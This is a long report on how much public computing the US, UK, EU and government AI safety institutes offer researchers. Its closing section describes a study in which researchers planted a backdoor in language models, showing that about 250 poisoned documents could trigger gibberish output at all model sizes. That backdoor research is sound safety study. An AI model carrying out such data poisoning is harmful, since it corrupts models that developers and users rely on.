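The pilot's original two years ended in January 2026. By then, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended an operations centre, and NSF had asked for proposals to run one. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* called for a "lean and sustainable" operation that would turn the pilot into a long-term programme.

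On 1 September 2026 NSF awarded the job to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with TACC. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought running the programme would require. NSF says the new centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, run a single national portal, and train and support users. It will also gradually take over work from the teams that run the pilot. The programme has over 25 private partners, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. Researchers who want to test OpenAI's claims may therefore need computing from a programme in which OpenAI is a partner.

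The centre makes it easier to find and use computing but doesn't add much of it. A second NSF programme, announced in August 2026, has a similar limitation. NSF will spend $100 million on State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, groups of universities, state governments, companies and charities that build or buy computing for their region. It plans to support up to ten at first, or $10 million each on average. NSF's money will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, and NSF expects the other partners to provide the computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that the partners would reach a scale that no federal programme "could achieve alone". How much computing a hub offers will therefore depend on its state's budget and local donors.

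NSF intends to keep NAIRR, but the programme has no basis of its own in law. The CREATE AI Act, which Congress has been considering, would provide one. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker reintroduced the bill in 2026 as S.4441, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer lead the House version, H.R.2385. Neither bill has become law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* confirms that NAIRR still lacked permanent status in September. Some coverage of the operations centre nevertheless described NAIRR as permanent, including *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) from Granted, a company that helps people find grants.

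The bill would establish NAIRR by law and require it to offer computing, datasets, training and places to test AI systems. It also includes "structured access to AI models", according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Access to finished models would help outsiders measure capabilities, but to check a scaling law they would still need the developer's small training runs or training recipe. Congress would also have to approve money for chips separately.

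### What NSF spends

NSF's published budgets make it hard to tell how much money goes to NAIRR. The programme belongs to NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which spent $249 million on about 380 award actions in the 2025 financial year, according to slides by NSF (2026). That total covers everything the office does, including networks, software and scientific data. The office spent about $245 million the year before, according to NSF. The money to build TACC's new facility comes from a separate account.

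NSF also publishes a total for artificial intelligence across all its departments, which includes research grants and education as well as infrastructure.

| Financial year | NSF's AI funding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $635.65 million | Plan |
| 2025 | $965.18 million | Plan |
| 2026 | $655.23 million | Request; final amount undecided in April 2026 |
| 2027 | $655.23 million | Request |

The figures for 2024 and the 2026 request come from NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and those for 2025 and 2027 come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). NSF promised in the first document to keep supporting the NAIRR pilot, and planned in the second to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. Neither AI chapter gives a separate amount for NAIRR. The 2027 request for all AI work is a third lower than the 2025 plan, so any extra money for NAIRR might have to come from other AI work.

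The administration's budget requests are a poor guide to what Congress will do. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting NSF's total budget by more than half, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, only 3 per cent less than the year before, according to AAU, an association of research universities. For 2027 the administration has again requested much less, $4.86 billion, of which $900 million is for an Antarctic icebreaker.

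A reported $400 million addition to NAIRR does not fit these figures, because it would be more than one and a half times the office's annual spending. The operations centre and the regional hubs total $135 million, and NSF will spread at least the centre's share over five years. NSF's planned AI spending did rise by $330 million between 2024 and 2025, but that increase covers the whole agency. Without a budget line or an award to support it, the $400 million shouldn't count as money available to outside researchers.

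NSF reports that it is giving $75 million, more than it has put into the operations centre, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, to develop fully open models for scientific research. Nvidia is contributing another $77 million. If the whole $152 million went on renting H100s, it would pay for about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the estimate for GPT-4. The real figure must be lower, because the project also has to pay its staff. But outsiders need a series of models with a public recipe to test scaling claims, and funding one open developer may produce more evidence about scaling than giving the same money to hundreds of small projects.

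### The Energy Department's larger machines

Researchers who need more computing than NAIRR can offer can apply to the Energy Department's INCITE programme, which awards time on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge and on Aurora and Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory. Awards are measured in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, which contains several AI chips. One nuclear physics project received 1 million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, according to INCITE (2026).

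Companies can also win computing time. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, lists 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for Type One Energy, which is designing a fusion power plant. It also lists 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for Qubit Pharmaceuticals, which is building AI models for drug research.

A Frontier node has four AMD processors with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, Type One Energy's award would provide 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the equivalent of 1.7 million H100-hours. That utilisation may be optimistic, because developers have written much of their training software for Nvidia chips. But even at half that rate, the award would be enough to repeat Chinchilla or to train ten models the size of the largest Delphi run. A team could extend a scaling ladder well beyond Delphi on an existing American machine if it won an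 award of this size, but it would have to compete with fusion, climate and medical research.

The department is now planning much larger machines. In October 2025 it announced two for Argonne with Nvidia, Equinox and Solstice. Equinox was to have 10,000 Blackwell chips and open in the first half of 2026, and Solstice was to have 100,000. AMD was to supply Oak Ridge with Lux, which uses MI355X chips, in early 2026 and Discovery, which uses MI430X chips, in 2028. The machines would serve the Genesis Mission, a federal effort President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

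In its 2027 budget request, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. It proposes to put them under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy. Renting H100s to repeat Grok 4's training run once would cost close to the same amount, $1.13 billion, but the supercomputers would last for years.

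The published plans describe the chips in more detail than the terms of access. Outside researchers can already use the department's machines through INCITE. If the department opened Solstice on the same terms, a team might get a few per cent of it, and 2 per cent for a year would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training run twice. If the department limited Solstice to Genesis projects, researchers could run independent tests of scaling claims there only if officials considered the tests part of the mission.

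The Genesis Mission may also receive private computing. National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from cloud providers, plans to donate $100 million in computing credits. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* (Romanian for "A new company donates $100 million to the White House") cites a Politico report with two anonymous sources. The White House declined to comment. Researchers could spend the credits only on computing. At the H100 index price, the credits would buy about 35 million GPU-hours, 35 times as many as Voltage Park gave to NAIRR, but they would buy fewer if the company charged a higher price.

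The table converts these amounts to FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation. It treats Baker's hours as H100 hours, and the last three rows use the specifications announced in 2025.

| Computing | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's NAIRR grant | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| All NAIRR allocations that CSET counted in 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 0.2% |
| Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 0.2% |
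| Type One Energy's award on Frontier | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 10% | 0.4% |
| National Compute's planned donation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 9% |
| All of Horizon for a year | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 times | 20% |
| All of Equinox for a year | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 12 times | 50% |
| All of Solstice for a year | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 118 times | 5 times |

Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks if no one else used it. An award of 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier equals about five days of the whole machine. Five days on all of Solstice would provide 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's training used but only 7 per cent of what Grok 4's used.

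## What do Britain, the European Union and other countries offer?

The largest award that outside researchers in Britain could apply for in 2026 was 1.4 million GPU-hours. That is enough to train Chinchilla three times, but only about 1/290 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The European Union plans data centres that could each repeat Grok 4's training run within months, but none is likely to open before 2028. Switzerland has already used a public machine to train a model with about 30 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

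### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives free computing time to British universities, companies and public bodies. Its main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU that has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, so an hour on one equals an H100-hour. A team with sole use of Isambard-AI at 35 per cent utilisation could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 18 weeks and Grok 4's in more than eight years.

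AIRR's second machine is at the University of Cambridge. Until recently it was Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. In October 2026 the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, updated its guidance for new users, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, to list a newer machine, Zenith, instead of Dawn.

The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD MI355X GPUs in each node but doesn't give the number of nodes. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers includes an unnamed Cambridge system with the same chips and 156,672 cores. If TOP500 counts each GPU's 256 compute units as cores, the system has exactly 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs. At AMD's 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per GPU, they would match roughly 1,500 H100s, a little over a quarter of Isambard-AI.

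IT Pro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers* describes the Cambridge upgrade as a sixfold increase in capacity for £36 million. Going by the manufacturers' figures for 16-bit arithmetic, 576 of the new chips are less than twice as fast as all of Dawn. The sixfold figure is probably based on less precise arithmetic, which newer chips do much faster.

### What one British project can get

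AIRR has several access routes, each with its own limit. The table converts the limits to FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Route | Who could apply | GPU-hours | FLOP | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 within three months | 1.2 × 10²² | 1/8 of the largest Delphi run |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 within three months | 2.5 × 10²² | 1/4 of the largest Delphi run |
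| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 within six months | Up to 1.9 × 10²³ | Nearly twice the largest Delphi run |
| Open access call (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million within 6 or 12 months | Up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Three times Chinchilla |
| All projects in the open access call | | Up to 8 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 47% of GPT-4 |

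A Gateway award is enough to train about 100 models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Researchers who have used more than 90 per cent of their hours can ask once for 50 per cent more. UKRI doesn't limit how often someone may apply, but each application must stand alone. A team therefore couldn't combine eight Gateway awards for one run the size of the largest Delphi model's.

The open access call offered much more. Its maximum award would cost about $3.9 million at the H100 index price and is slightly smaller than the Frontier award that Type One Energy won in the United States. A team could use the maximum award to train one model with ten times the FLOP of the largest Delphi run and still have about 40 per cent of its hours left for smaller models. But the call's budget would cover only five awards of that size, and the call gave priority to scientific fields such as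 fusion and medicine.

*AI open access call* also required applicants to show that they had used GPUs before and couldn't make progress without more of them, so a new team would normally need a smaller award first. Successful projects receive no money for staff, and companies must pay part of the project's cost. For industrial research at a small company, the free computing can make up at most 70 per cent of the total.

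### A twentyfold expansion by 2030

The government has promised to expand AIRR twentyfold, from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The science and technology department's *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) sets aside over £1 billion for the expansion, and annual investment should pass £300 million in 2029. Part of the computing will go to the government's own AI Security Institute.

Measuring AIRR in "AI exaFLOPS" makes it look faster than it would be in most training runs. Isambard-AI, which had most of AIRR's computing power in 2025, is rated at 21 AI exaFLOPS, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each of its 5,448 chips. That is four times the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It matches Nvidia's figure for 8-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model. Developers rarely use that shortcut in large training runs.

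If the government keeps measuring in the same unit, 420 AI exaFLOPS will equal about 106,000 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, they could do 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run twice. If the government starts counting the 4-bit speed of newer chips, it could meet the target with much less computing power for training. Even if the unit stays the same, AIRR would fall further behind. At fivefold growth a year, frontier runs would become about 3,000 times larger between 2025 and 2030, while AIRR would grow by a factor of 20.

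Plans for the next machine suggest that much of the new capacity won't be for training at all. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invites organisations to host a £750 million supercomputer with many chips designed for inference, which means running finished models. DSIT expects to spend £150 million on new kinds of inference chips and another £250 million on specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million must pay for general-purpose AI chips as well as the data centre. (The roadmap also promises up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but that is a separate project.)

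The first part of the AIRR machine should open in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts, and the complete system should have 20 to 30 megawatts by the 2029–30 financial year. The forum estimate for Mythos 5 assumed about 300 megawatts for a single training run. Outsiders could use the inference chips to test many finished models, but a scaling ladder would have to fit on the general-purpose part, alongside other projects. DSIT also plans an AIRR Cloud service, which might add some training capacity.

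### How much demand AIRR faces

*The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises two studies that the government published in November 2026 on how people use AIRR and how much computing they will need. The consultancy London Economics found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on AIRR, and that the machines had enough capacity during the period it examined. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. But London Economics saw early signs of a shortage as Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, began offering computing to start-ups.

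The machines are also ageing. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place in the TOP500 ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

The second study, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimated current British demand at 33 billion to 40 billion H100-hours a year and projected that it would reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of current demand, which is hard to reconcile with the capacity of Britain's public machines. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI and Zenith together could supply only about 60 million H100-hours a year if every chip ran all the time. Britain's other public machines can't make up the difference.

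The total looks doubtful even without the 15 per cent. Supplying 33 billion hours would take 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than twice the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Technopolis may be right that demand will grow about thirtyfold, faster than AIRR's planned expansion, but planners shouldn't rely on its absolute figures until someone explains the difference.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

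European countries buy many of their largest research computers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Three EU programmes provide €4.1 billion, which national governments match, according to EuroHPC slides on the Polish government's website, gov.pl. Researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe can apply for time on the computers.

EuroHPC JU has bought 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, according to its *Two new EuroHPC systems join TOP500* (2026). It calls these two Europe's first exascale systems, meaning they reach at least 1 exaFLOPS. In the June 2026 TOP500 ranking, JUPITER was the only European machine to have reached that speed.

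TOP500 measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need and AI training doesn't. JUPITER's score of 1 exaFLOPS therefore greatly understates how fast it can train a language model. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of roughly 24 exaFLOPS. A team with sole use of them at 35 per cent utilisation could repeat GPT-4's training run in a month and Grok 4's in just under two years.

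Some of the other machines use older chips. heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* lists AMD's MI250X for LUMI in Finland, which was the world's ninth-fastest computer in November 2025. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reports that EuroHPC has chosen Bull, a recently renationalised French manufacturer, to lead the work on LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI.

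EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. These centres provide access to supercomputers and technical help, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. Thirteen "antennas" offer support in places without an AI factory.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, is the clearest example of how much computing one European project can get. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5 per cent of its total computing capacity for a year. It didn't give a figure in GPU-hours, but we can make a rough estimate from the four largest established machines: JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. Their combined 16-bit peak is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, 2.5 per cent of that would provide about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, six times the maximum British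 award and half the estimate for GPT-4.

That is also only about half of what a conventional 400-billion-parameter model needs at the Chinchilla ratio. The winner could train on less data or build a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium will build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

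### Gigafactories that could repeat a frontier run

The EU now wants much larger facilities, called AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites groups of companies, investors and public bodies to build up to seven of them. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, lists four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories. Three to four times JUPITER's chip count is close to the 75,000 and 100,000 minimums.

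If the chips were no faster than H100s, 75,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven months at 35 per cent utilisation. Blackwell chips could do it in a little over three months.

Public users will get only part of this capacity. The companies will own and run the gigafactories, while the EU and national governments buy computing time for researchers, public bodies and businesses in the participating countries. w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion ($11.5 billion), with at least €20 billion from private investors. If the full €10 billion went on computing time at the H100 index price, it would buy about 4.1 billion GPU-hours. That is enough to repeat Grok 4's run ten times, but those hours would have to serve every public user at all seven sites for several years.

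Governments still have to find much of this money. Eighteen EU countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, have agreed to buy computing time jointly, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But EuroHPC JU expects most of the public funding to come from the next long-term EU budget, which begins in 2028.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 for one group of projects and 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC JU extended the second deadline so that governments could complete national budget procedures.

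The winners should start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, or in the second half of 2028 if everything goes to plan. If the compute used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs will use around 10²⁹ FLOP by then. A medium-sized gigafactory with Blackwell chips could do about 2 per cent of that in a year, so it could repeat a 2025 frontier run quite easily, but not a 2028 one.

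### What public machines have already trained

Three finished models give a better idea of what researchers can do with public computing than peak speeds or application limits. BigScience, an international collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, built BLOOM in 2022 with a grant of time on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. A European team used MareNostrum 5, one of the EuroHPC machines, to train the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in 2025. They trained it on the centre's Alps machine, which has more than 10,000 GH200 chips.

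| | BLOOM | EuroLLM-9B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 9 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Chips | 384 A100s | 400 H100s | 4,096 GH200s |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million (on A100s) | About 180,000 | About 8.8 million |
| FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of Grok 4's compute | 0.08% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

The FLOP figures come from the formula 6 × N × D. BLOOM's GPU-hours are from BigScience's records. The EuroLLM figure assumes 35 per cent utilisation. The Apertus figure is based on its developers' estimate that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions.

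BLOOM and EuroLLM would both have fitted within the maximum British award, but Apertus would not. Its 70-billion-parameter model needed more GPU-hours than the entire 2026 open access call offered to all projects. Unlike most applicants, the Swiss team also had the supercomputer's operator as a partner. Apertus is therefore good evidence of what a country can do when it makes one model a national project, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary applicant could expect.

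The Swiss run also suggests that 35 per cent utilisation is optimistic. Dividing the run's FLOP by what 4,096 chips could do at peak speed in 90 days gives about 20 per cent. The same calculation gives 32 per cent for BLOOM. At the Swiss rate, the maximum British award would provide about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁴. That is still ten times the largest Delphi run, but a team planning a scaling ladder would have to leave out some of the larger models.

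None of the three projects set out to test a scaling law. Apertus comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens. Two final losses are too few to determine the five constants in the Chinchilla formula, and they can't be used to estimate the effect of training on more or less data. BigScience trained several smaller versions of BLOOM, but it trained the largest on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the Chinchilla ratio. It had settled on BLOOM's design before Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla results.

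The teams' priorities suited their goal of building useful multilingual models, but a team testing scaling would have divided the computing differently. At the Swiss team's efficiency, the 8.8 million GPU-hours used for the larger Apertus model could have supported about 60 runs the size of Delphi's largest. The Swiss team did publish its training code, data preparation methods and checkpoints saved during training, so other researchers can study how the model developed without repeating the whole run.

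## What do government AI safety institutes do with their computing?

Government AI safety institutes mainly test models that companies have already trained. Training a model takes hundreds to millions of times more computing than testing it, so an institute can examine the leading models without owning a large machine. But test scores for a finished model don't show how it would have performed if its developer had used more or less computing. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests models, but none has published how many chips or GPU-hours it uses.

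### Why testing costs so much less than training

Testing a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 2 × N × T FLOP. Training it on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, because training also involves correcting the parameters. Training therefore takes about 3 × D / T times as much computing as the test, whatever the model's size.

Training a model can take far more computing than testing it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, which takes 2.0 × 10²² FLOP per model. They tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without a particular phrase at the end. If each prompt and its answer totalled 1,000 tokens, one round of testing used 600,000 tokens, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training took 1.3 million times as much. At 35 per cent utilisation, a single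 H100 would need almost two years for the training and 45 seconds for the test.

Tests of the most capable models use far more tokens, because the models work through long tasks step by step. If an institute gave Llama 3.1 405B 10,000 attempts at difficult tasks, at a million tokens each, the tests would take 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/4,700 of the computing used to train the model. At 5 per cent utilisation, a cautious figure for generating long answers, they would take about 45,000 GPU-hours and cost $128,000 at the H100 index price. Repeating the training run would cost $86 million. Very long inputs add work that the formula leaves out, but even a bill five times as high would be less than 1 per cent of the training cost.

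The institute wouldn't need many chips at once either. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight H100s each can hold the model. A closed model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the institute needs only an account and enough credit.

AI safety institutes spend most of their money on people. The think tank IFP estimated that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. IFP set the computing budget at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million. Evaluators have to design the tests, try different software around a model to get its best performance, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see how it reached an answer. If CAISI spent the $5.7 million on training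 instead, it could rent about 2 million GPU-hours, or 12 per cent of what GPT-4's training run would take.

### Why test scores don't settle scaling claims

A test measures a model's performance but not the compute used to train it. The institute may not know how much compute a closed model used, and testing a scaling claim with Epoch AI's compute estimates would be circular where those estimates are derived from test scores.

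Even knowing the compute of two models wouldn't tell us why one does better, because their developers probably also used different data, architectures and amounts of reinforcement learning. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This comparison is useful to a government worried about hackers, but it measures progress by release date. The open models could have narrowed the gap through more compute or better training recipes, or because their developers trained them on answers from closed models.

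Testing is much more informative when someone else has already trained a scaling ladder and published the FLOP of each run. An institute could then test every model in the ladder with little compute and see how a particular ability changes with scale. It could also test a frontier model against a forecast that its developer published in advance.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests leading models before and after their release. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It also has priority access to "over £1.5 billion of compute" in AIRR and Britain's exascale supercomputing programme.

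The £1.5 billion is the total cost of the machines, which AISI shares with universities and companies. AISI hasn't published its share, so nobody outside government can calculate how many FLOP it gets. If it received a tenth of Isambard-AI for a year, it would have about 4.8 million GPU-hours, or 28 per cent of what GPT-4's training run would take. This amount is more than three times the largest award open to outside researchers in 2026. Priority access probably matters most for timing, because an institute with a few weeks to test an unreleased model can't wait for the next round of applications.

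AISI's annual budget is about $87 million at $1.32 to the pound. If AISI spent all of it on computing, it could rent 31 million H100-hours but would have nothing left to pay the staff who do the testing. That is enough computing to repeat GPT-4's training run almost twice, but only 8 per cent of what Grok 4's training run used.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government didn't say in the announcement how many years the money must cover or how much of it will pay for computing. The money would nearly triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about 45 per cent if spread evenly over four.

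The same package shows how much governments value access to finished models. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that a separate biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, about three times AISI's annual budget. Researchers can use model credits to ask existing models many questions, but not to train a scaling ladder.

AISI also supports outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) are among the funders. Besides money, grantees can receive credits for cloud computing or for using finished models.

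AWS agreed to provide up to £5 million of the cloud credits, according to the UK government. The full amount would buy about 2.3 million GPU-hours at the H100 index price, although AWS may charge more. An equal split among 60 projects would give each one 39,000 hours, half of what the largest Delphi run needs, but the actual split isn't public. The programme has closed to applications, and AISI thinks a similar one in 2026 is unlikely.

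### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate toward national security and foreign AI.

CAISI has much less money than its British counterpart. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current funding at $11 million and the administration's 2027 request at $28 million. IFP's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

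NIST's slides give no figures for CAISI's staff or computing. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and no computing. The extra money requested for 2027 would fund testing commercial systems, analysing Chinese models and "assessing the state of AI progress". The last of these might include a scaling study, but even the full $28 million would rent only about 60 per cent of the GPU-hours needed to repeat GPT-4's training run.

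Outside forecasters can use CAISI's assessments only if they're published. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order to stop publishing results from CAISI's tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter doesn't establish whether the reports were true. CAISI's page on the NIST website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model that AISI also tested. Other researchers could repeat that assessment without CAISI's help because anyone can download GLM-5.2, but they couldn't do so for an unreleased American model.

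### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission says it can evaluate models, demand information from developers and impose penalties. Britain's AISI, by contrast, relies mainly on companies' cooperation for early access to models. The AI Office could in principle use its legal powers to ask a developer for the training compute behind a claim, which testing would not reveal.

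Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that the office had more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Recruitment will bring the total to about 165, according to the trade publication Forkast, but the new posts include lawyers and paralegals as well as technologists.

The think tank Pour Demain considers the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget too small for its duties. It recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission hasn't published a figure for the office's computing or said whether the office has priority on Europe's shared supercomputers, so outsiders can't tell whether it has enough computing for its evaluations.

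### A training study across four model sizes

In Souly and colleagues' study, an institute went beyond testing finished models. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wanted to know how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to change its behaviour. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, so attacking a larger model would take more documents. To test that assumption, the researchers had to control the training data themselves.

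They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Each malicious document began with ordinary text, followed by the phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much data, to separate the effect of model size from that of data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents, repeating every version three times with different random starting points. The FLOP figures in the table come from the formula 6 × N × D.

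| Parameters | Training tokens | Models | FLOP per model | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 27 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 27 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ to 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 5.3 × 10²² |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| All sizes | | 72 | | 2.5 × 10²³ |

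Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish using perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if adding the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 malicious documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the data, as one earlier study assumed, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

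The strength of the effect varied. In Anthropic's published graphs, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the increases in the four sizes ended much closer together. The evidence is therefore stronger for the number of documents needed for success than for the attack working equally well at every size.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest models took 470 times as many FLOP to train as the smallest. Grok 4 took about 25,000 times as many as the largest of these models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or more harmful behaviour.

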